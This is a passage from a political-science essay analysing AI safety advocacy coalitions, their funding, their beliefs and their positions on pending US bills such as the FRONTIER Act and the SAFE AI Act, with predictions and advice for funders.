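The grassroots groups have volunteers but little money. PauseAI is active in more than 15 countries, but da Rui and Fournes expected its funds to last only until October 2026. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls such groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates used to run one, and most of the groups wrote their own entries in the post, so the post is partly an appeal for donations. Still, PauseAI's budget is clearly smaller than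 Redwood's grant.

A group with little money might be less vulnerable to losing it. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* observed that local chapters mostly run themselves, but asked what would happen to the central services they use if the funding stopped. The chapters might still be able to meet, but campaigns across a dozen countries would be much harder to organise.

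### What the members believe

No survey seems to have compared the policy core beliefs of all these groups. Their public statements allow a rough comparison, though organisations may adapt what they say to suit donors or allies. In the table, the rows on children and on faith and family are based on principles in the declaration, which groups with those concerns endorsed but may not have written.

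| Main concern | What the problem is | Who is responsible | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (da Rui and Fournes) | People may lose control of superintelligent systems | AI companies in a race, and governments that fail to stop it | Agree on a binding international treaty to pause advanced AI |
| Present harms (Pull The Plug) | AI affects industries, communities and the environment without public consent | A handful of American technology companies | Pay for citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions |
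| Jobs (Economic Policy Institute) | AI at work threatens livelihoods and workers' rights | Employers who use it without safeguards | Put protections for workers into federal AI law |
| Children (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*) | Chatbots exploit children's emotional attachment | The companies that make them | Require tests before release and punish executives for the worst cases |
| Faith and family (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*) | AI may take the place of family, friends and faith communities | Companies that want machines to replace people | Protect religious practice and refuse AI legal personhood |

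The row on present harms draws on the *About Us* page of Pull The Plug, a British grassroots movement. Campaigners in the United States describe the problem similarly in the Action Network petition *No AI money in politics*, which blames technology "oligarchs" for surveillance, job losses and data centres that communities did not agree to.

These groups share a suspicion of large AI companies and a belief that government should restrain them. These beliefs are part of a policy core, but the groups disagree about which harm matters most and what causes it. They agree more fully on a few measures, such as testing AI before release and making companies liable for harm. A parents' group and PauseAI can both support a law on testing, though the parents may want tests to show whether a chatbot encourages suicide, while PauseAI worries about whether anyone could shut the system down.

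Even the agreement on instruments has limits. Project Liberty's institute signed the declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants to build better AI, whereas PauseAI's main demand is to stop building the most advanced kind. These aims are compatible as long as the better AI isn't too powerful, but the allies might disagree about how powerful is too powerful.

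Suppose a company proves that its new model will always accept a shutdown command, then uses it to replace half the country's call-centre workers. A union would object strongly, but PauseAI might say little, because Da Rui and Fournes oppose superintelligence only until people know how to keep it safe and under control. A treaty that froze AI at its present level could satisfy PauseAI and still leave the union's members competing with existing software.

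Some of these differences also exist within organisations. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter's leaders try to steer every discussion with politicians back to extinction. So an organisation can have a stable, explicit core belief that many of its supporters only partly share.

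Groups may also disagree about methods. After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that people outside the AI safety community celebrated while those inside it condemned the violence. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI will not ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons behind opposing views of AI risk. They used language models to break down guests' arguments on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into 1,943 conclusions and their premises. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for where the reasoning diverged.

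On extinction and jobs, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. On AI and human relationships, values and definitions mattered more, such as whether time with an artificial companion counts as real connection. The podcast's guests are not a sample of advocacy groups, and Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, not one set of allies with another. Still, the result suggests that a coalition against AI companies contains both kinds of disagreement. New evidence is more likely to settle disagreements about whether AI will destroy jobs than disagreements about the purpose of friendship.

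### Did funders manufacture the movement?

Some critics think rich donors have created most of this alarm. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has long argued that a few effective altruist donors fund many apparently separate organisations, and she published a map of the movement's funding in October 2026.

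Other critics object to how funders spend the money. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, mocks their choice of problem by imagining drone policy run the same way. In this scenario, funders pay recent graduates and bloggers to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, instead of employing aviation experts to study collisions. Greenwood takes ordinary safety regulation seriously and thinks the funding has gone to the wrong people.

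The critics are right that a few donors have shaped the professional part of the field, as Berger more or less concedes in the remark about Redwood. Donors who fund dozens of groups can also make one opinion look like many. But donors may have found people already worried about AI and paid them to work on it full time.

The charge is much weaker against the unions and churches, which have their own members and income and existed long before anyone funded AI safety. It also fits PauseAI poorly, which has had little money. Public concern seems real too. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. Funders may therefore have turned a widespread but weak opinion into organised pressure, rather than invented it.

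Supporters of regulation often reply that the industry spends heavily too. Its main political committee, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, according to Hashim and Irwin, including $8.2 million against one candidate for Congress. It reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested.

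On these figures, the safety side had outspent Leading the Future, although the $48 million covers many groups and donors and the $28.4 million covers only one network. The reply shows that both sides are spending money, but it doesn't explain where the safety movement came from.

Surprisingly, some people who want to stop AI have suspicions similar to Sacks's about Anthropic. One comment on da Rui and Fournes's post relays a fear that skilled political operators, perhaps including AI companies, will take over any mass movement and use it to shut out competitors. The comment draws a comparison with the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency that was supposed to restrain the railways but may have ended up protecting them. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but people on both sides will probably find that harder to accept as more of the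 money comes from Anthropic shares.

### Is AI policy still a nascent subsystem?

AI policy still looks fairly young by the indicators researchers use for new issues. Officials are still deciding who should handle AI and under which laws. Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state AI laws without creating an equivalent federal standard. Hashim and Irwin also report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors, using a consumer protection argument from an earlier case against Meta. In the same week, a body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and asked for a report on AI risk.

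Beliefs are also unsettled, at least outside the specialist groups. Many PauseAI supporters care about other things more than extinction, and most of the public has an opinion about AI but doesn't yet treat it as a priority. The mixture of partners is also typical of an early stage, when organisations haven't had to argue about details.

The subsystem is maturing quickly, though. Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, so some people in the field have held much the same beliefs for as long as the framework's first hypothesis requires. The two sides also gained money, candidates and a recognisable enemy in the midterms. In Garic and Leifeld's terms, they seem to be moving from differentiation towards consolidation, at least on whether to regulate AI at all.

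Some disputes over AI may never belong to a separate AI subsystem. The lawsuits over children follow the fight over social media, and the workers' letter continues an older argument about employers' power. If established subsystems absorb these disputes, the parents and unions may return to their old allies, leaving the catastrophic-risk groups in a smaller coalition whose members agree on more.

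## What the framework predicts for funded AI risk alliances

If the parents and unions have gone back to their old allies by 2030, it might be because they never shared the catastrophic-risk groups' core beliefs, or because funding for the joint work ended. Either explanation would be easy to give afterwards, so it helps to write down in advance what each view predicts.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith made no predictions about grants. The four predictions in the table follow from their premises only if we also assume that a grant doesn't change what its recipients believe. That assumption is reasonable, because the evidence that joint work changes people's beliefs is weak, but it could be wrong.

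| Prediction | Premise in the framework | The resource view's rival | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| When grants fall, members who share no policy core belief leave first | Shared policy core beliefs keep people working together without payment | Members with no other income and little need of their partners leave first, whatever they believe | The order in which members stop coordinating, compared with their beliefs and budgets before the cut |
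| Alliances hold on instruments such as disclosure rules, and split when a bill forces a choice between core beliefs | People give up secondary aspects before the policy core | Alliances split between groups with different funders, or when members compete for one grant | Which allies back a bill that trades one member's main concern for another's |
| A shared opponent holds members together without grants, and its defeat loosens the alliance | The devil shift makes members afraid to stop | Members stay while the money lasts, with or without an opponent | Joint work before and after the opponent loses, in alliances whose income hasn't changed |
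| While the issue is new, today's partners are weak evidence of later ones | Beliefs in a nascent subsystem are unsettled | Partners stay the same as long as the main funders do | How many of the partners of 2026 still work together in the 2030s |

### Who leaves when grants fall

In the earlier inequality, a member stays as long as *p* × *L* + *m* + *g* is greater than *c*. A funding cut lowers *g* for every funded member at once. On the belief view, members who share the policy core can stay despite the cut because *L*, their loss if the opponents win, is large. On the resource view, whether a member stays depends more on whether it can pay its staff without the grant and what it still needs from its partners.

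Some departures wouldn't help to separate the two views. Both predict that a committed group with its own income will stay and that an uncommitted group living on the grant will leave. The useful cases are a committed group with no other money, which PauseAI might resemble, and an uncommitted one with a steady income, such as a trade union. Suppose an alliance has forty members, ten of each kind, and these numbers leave after a cut:

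| | Has its own income | Depends on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the core beliefs | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Doesn't share them | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Seven of the 20 members who share the core beliefs left, compared with 11 of the 20 who don't, a gap of 20 percentage points. Fifteen of the 20 grant-dependent members left, compared with 3 of the 20 with their own income, a gap of 60 points. Both views would then be partly right, but money would have mattered more.

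A researcher would have to ask members what they believe about AI before the funding cut, because inferring their beliefs from who stayed would guarantee that beliefs appeared to explain staying. The researcher could also check whether the six committed but grant-dependent groups that left still share drafts and news with the others. If they do, they may still want to take part but lack the means.

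A donor who moves to another cause, as the main funder of the tobacco coalitions did, would provide a cleaner test than a crash in AI shares. A crash would cut many of these grants for a reason unrelated to the recipients' beliefs, but it might also persuade people that AI is less powerful than they had feared, which would lower *L* along with *g*.

### When a bill forces a choice

The framework's second hypothesis is that allies agree on the policy core and argue about details. In many AI risk alliances, members instead agree on a few measures but disagree about what the problem is. These alliances are closer to what the framework calls coalitions of convenience. They should last as long as the measures under discussion don't require any member to give up its main concern.

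A disclosure rule is easy for all of them to support. A bill that required developers to get approval for advanced models but overrode state laws on children's chatbots would be much harder to support. PauseAI might accept it as a step towards a halt, while a parents' group would lose the laws it had campaigned for.

This prediction is hard to falsify because a defender of the framework can decide after a dispute whether it concerned the core or secondary aspects, depending on whether the allies split. A researcher could prevent this by asking each group, before anyone drafts the bill, which demand it would refuse to trade for anything else. Karimo and colleagues' work on divisive beliefs suggests another rival prediction, that allies will split over whatever question is most disputed at the time, even a technical one such as who carries out the audits.

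### When the opponent weakens

The industry's main political committee, Leading the Future, has been a convenient common opponent, but by October 2026 it was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin report that a spokesman for Ron Conway, one of its founding donors, said Conway regretted giving it money. The committee still had more than $20 million in cash, though, and Hashim and Irwin expected it to return with a more partisan plan for 2028.

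The alliances haven't yet seen their opponent defeated, and if it is, the AI companies themselves may take its place. A more partisan opponent could also divide them. If the committee supported mainly Republicans, the Democrats in an alliance would feel threatened, while their Republican partners might gain from its money. The members would then lack the shared fear that the framework's premise requires.

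Researchers could measure the fear by asking members how much they think Leading the Future has spent. A typical guess several times the true figure would be a fairly clear sign of the devil shift. Under the framework, members who guess higher should then be more likely to keep attending meetings when grants fall, whereas on the resource view the guess should make no difference.

Since an opponent's defeat can also reduce donations, the table specifies alliances whose income hasn't changed.

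### Partners now and later

Testing the prediction about new issues requires only lists of partners from different years. Suppose 20 groups sign a letter in 2026 and 25 sign a similar one in 2032, with 9 groups signing both. There are 36 different groups in total, so the overlap is 9/36, or 25 percent. The framework would predict a higher overlap between 2032 and 2038, once beliefs have settled.

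Kammerer and Ingold's Swiss data show a rise of this kind. But turnover among funders could produce the same pattern, since a young field's donors change too. Of the four predictions, this one is the least helpful for separating the effects of belief from those of money. Its main practical use is as a warning against reading much into the long lists of supporters that AI declarations attract.

### The FRONTIER Act

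A bill that has gone through several versions since June 2026 offers a small early test. Its original sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

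Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to *ICYMI*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

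Several groups published opinions of the July bill. That September, twenty organisations also wrote to the Senate about what any AI law should contain.

| Group | Opinion of the July bill | Signed the September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | The best proposal so far, after opposing the June draft | Yes |
| Encode AI, an AI safety group | A step in the right direction, with important issues left | Yes |
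| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group | Better than the draft, but in need of critical changes | Yes |
| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | The strongest federal proposal so far, but state laws should stand until their replacements are ready | No |
| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank | The right balance, with light rules and outside auditors | No |

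The opinions of Encode, AVERI and FAI come from *What They're Saying*, a release by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Sponsors use such releases to collect praise, so this one is a poor guide to how much opposition there was.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. ARI also objects that the bill would leave developers to judge whether releasing a high-risk model is worth the danger, and would give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

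FAI liked the bill partly because it lacked the binding government standards that ARI wanted. FAI approves of licensing independent organisations to assess developers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Both groups could support audits, but an amendment adding binding standards would please ARI and might lose FAI's support. The belief view predicts this kind of split.

The July disagreement between ARI and Public Knowledge had a different result: both signed the September letter, which ARI (2026) published. A Senate draft at the time would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At a minimum, the signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

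This fits the framework's expectation that allies can disagree about details and stay allied, but two months is a short time and a signature takes little effort. The resource view can also explain Public Knowledge's change of position. Trahan says the sponsors worked with the group to address its concerns, so the group gained influence over the text and the sponsors gained a useful endorsement. The sponsors also fixed the clause the group had objected to, so we can't tell whether access or agreement won its support.

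The letter's signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as the Future of Life Institute, and all agreed that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The consumer and family groups may share more of the policy core than their usual campaigns suggest, or they may have accepted a sentence that mattered more to their partners. Children's safety appears in the letter only as one of several further measures that deserve attention.

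Trahan has since revised the bill again, without Obernolte formally signed on. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it now leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. They prefer the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Its sponsors also promise not to restrict the states. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office.

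The opinions in the table concern the July text, so they don't show where the groups stand on either of these drafts. The September letter does let us say what each view expects. Suppose that in 2027 Congress is willing to pass the revised FRONTIER Act but not the SAFE AI Act:

- On the belief view, groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, should hold out for binding standards. Consumer and family groups could more easily accept the bill, because it protects the state laws they rely on.
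- On the resource view, groups with the same main funder should make the same choice. Groups that need Trahan's cooperation on other matters should support the bill whatever they think of it.
- On the conditional view, the allies should stick together more closely while the industry is fighting the bill hard, and divide more readily if it stops.

A different compromise would put pressure on other members. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI law has to replace state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A sponsor who needed votes from lawmakers who agree with this might propose a bill that combines binding standards with an override of state laws. That would give the catastrophic-risk groups more reason to accept and the child safety groups more reason to refuse. We couldn't predict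 from party alone who would want this trade, since Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praises the act for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

If the twenty signatories all rejected both compromises, the prediction that they would split would be wrong. They might also all endorse every bill on offer, but they would give up nothing by doing so, and we would learn very little from it.

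A dispute in October 2026 bears on whether money keeps allies from criticizing their funders. Safety advocates objected to a leaked bill written by Anthropic, which backs the safety committee Public First and whose shares may soon finance much of the field. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive.

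The belief view predicts this reaction from advocates when a rich ally opposes them on a core question. The resource view predicts that the loudest critics will be the groups with the least to gain from Anthropic's money, but checking this would require their financial accounts. Most of the new donors also couldn't sell their shares yet. A better test would compare what the same groups say about Anthropic in 2026 and 2028, separating those that receive money from its employees in between from those that don't.

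### Agreement without a shared theory

An alliance may not need common beliefs at all. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes the strongest case for this in AI policy. The paper is about scholars, who seemed divided between those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. Stix and Maas thought that people exaggerated the division, and that even a deep one need not prevent cooperation.

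Stix and Maas take their solution from constitutional law. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Stix and Maas recommend this when the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve in the time available and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

They suggest several areas where the two camps could work together. One is rules for publishing AI research that criminals or others could misuse. Some people would support these rules to protect vulnerable groups now, others because they worry about the open development of far more powerful systems later. Other areas include military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI to monitor or manipulate citizens.

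Stix and Maas also argue that divided experts lose influence. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left a caricature of nanotechnology and what Stix and Maas consider a missed opportunity. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Cases chosen to illustrate a point can't prove it, and scientists with a common training probably find it easier to cooperate than a union and a family-policy institute. Still, the missile case suggests that agreement on a specific policy can be enough to achieve something large.

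Stix and Maas acknowledge three risks in agreements that avoid the underlying questions. Such an agreement may break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also rest on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They want these agreements to stay close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

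By that standard, the September letter is a better agreement than *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose supporters endorse only its "spirit". But even the letter leaves open what the binding standards should require. A group that wants tests for emotional manipulation and one that wants tests for resistance to shutdown could compete for a new regulator's attention.

Stix and Maas disagree with the belief view less than they may appear to, mostly over whether an alliance has to last to be worth having. They call these agreements a stopgap and don't claim that the agreements last. Sabatier would probably have said the same of a coalition of convenience.

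### Three objections

The framework grew out of studies that followed policies for a decade or more, but Congress could pass the main AI laws within a few years. For a single bill, an alliance that lasts until the vote is probably enough, so its prospects for 2036 hardly matter.

However, much of the work starts after the vote. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. Officials would then have to decide what the safety standards say and how fast developers may increase their models' capabilities. Companies would have strong reason to keep lobbying, and an alliance that had disbanded could not oppose them. The relevant period is probably longer than one campaign, though it may well be shorter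 than ten years.

A second objection is that grants may give members time to develop shared beliefs. People in a new field haven't had long to work out what they think, so a group that doesn't share the coalition's core beliefs today might come to share them if a funder supported its participation for five years. A cut in the second year would then remove groups that would have stayed after a cut in the seventh, and the predicted departures would reflect the timing of the cut more than the groups' beliefs.

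That is plausible for groups with no firm view of AI. But people can also discover over time that they disagree, as in Garic and Leifeld's model. Five years of meetings might therefore split a vague alliance into two clear ones. A funder could learn which is happening before the grant ends by asking members the same questions each year.

Visible funding may also damage an alliance's credibility. Critics already describe AI safety groups as the creation of a few rich donors, and public opinion is one of the six resources on the framework's list. If joining a funded alliance harms a member's reputation by an amount *r*, the grant gives it a reason to stay only when *g* is greater than *r*. A small research group may not notice the harm. A church or union, whose own members might ask who is paying, could be better off in the alliance without the money.

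The best example of this drawback so far comes from the opposing coalition, where protests by OpenAI's staff led Greg Brockman to withdraw his planned donation to Leading the Future. If he had given quietly, the donation might have gone through, but the reaction would have been worse if people had found out. Safety groups would probably do best to publish their donors and let members with their own income speak for the alliance, though that wouldn't satisfy critics who think the donors chose the cause.

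### What a funder could do

A funder who accepts the belief view should choose groups by what they did before they had a grant. If an organisation has already campaigned on AI with volunteers and borrowed rooms, that is better evidence of its beliefs than any application form. The funder should spend the money mainly on a secretariat, since committed members will attend without being paid and paying for attendance attracts members who won't stay. Before the last payment, the funder should help the members agree on how to share the cost of the secretariat.

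On the resource view, the funder should look for groups that need one another. For example, a technical lab that can test models but has few supporters could work with a teachers' union that has many supporters but can't test a chatbot. Two labs with identical opinions have less to exchange. It makes sense to pay members for work the others will use, such as test results or a draft bill, but paying them to attend makes them dependent on the funder alone. A secretariat is worth paying for if it provides something members would miss, such as legal advice.

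Ending the grant is more dangerous on this view. The funder would need to find replacement donors, preferably ones whose wealth doesn't depend on AI shares, or set aside a reserve. If the secretariat costs $300,000 a year, $900,000 would keep it running for three years during the search for new donors.

Under the conditional view, a funder's choice depends on the state of the dispute. While the issue is new, the funder might support occasional contact among many different groups rather than weekly meetings, which require more agreement than the members have. As the sides become clearer, it could give more to the groups that have kept working together. This costs less than backing one large coalition early, but Congress may write the main laws before the funder increases its support.

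Reducing grants in steps is useful under any of the three views. In the worked example, halving every grant would make member E leave and leave D with no net gain from staying, while A, B and C would still benefit. The funder would learn this while it could still respond. It should watch what the members do together, not only whether the secretariat is still open.

A funder that only wants to pass one law can ignore much of this. It could pay very different groups to support the same bill for two years and accept that they will then stop working together. But it should tell them at the start that the alliance is temporary, because a union that expects a ten-year partnership will plan differently from one that expects a two-year campaign.
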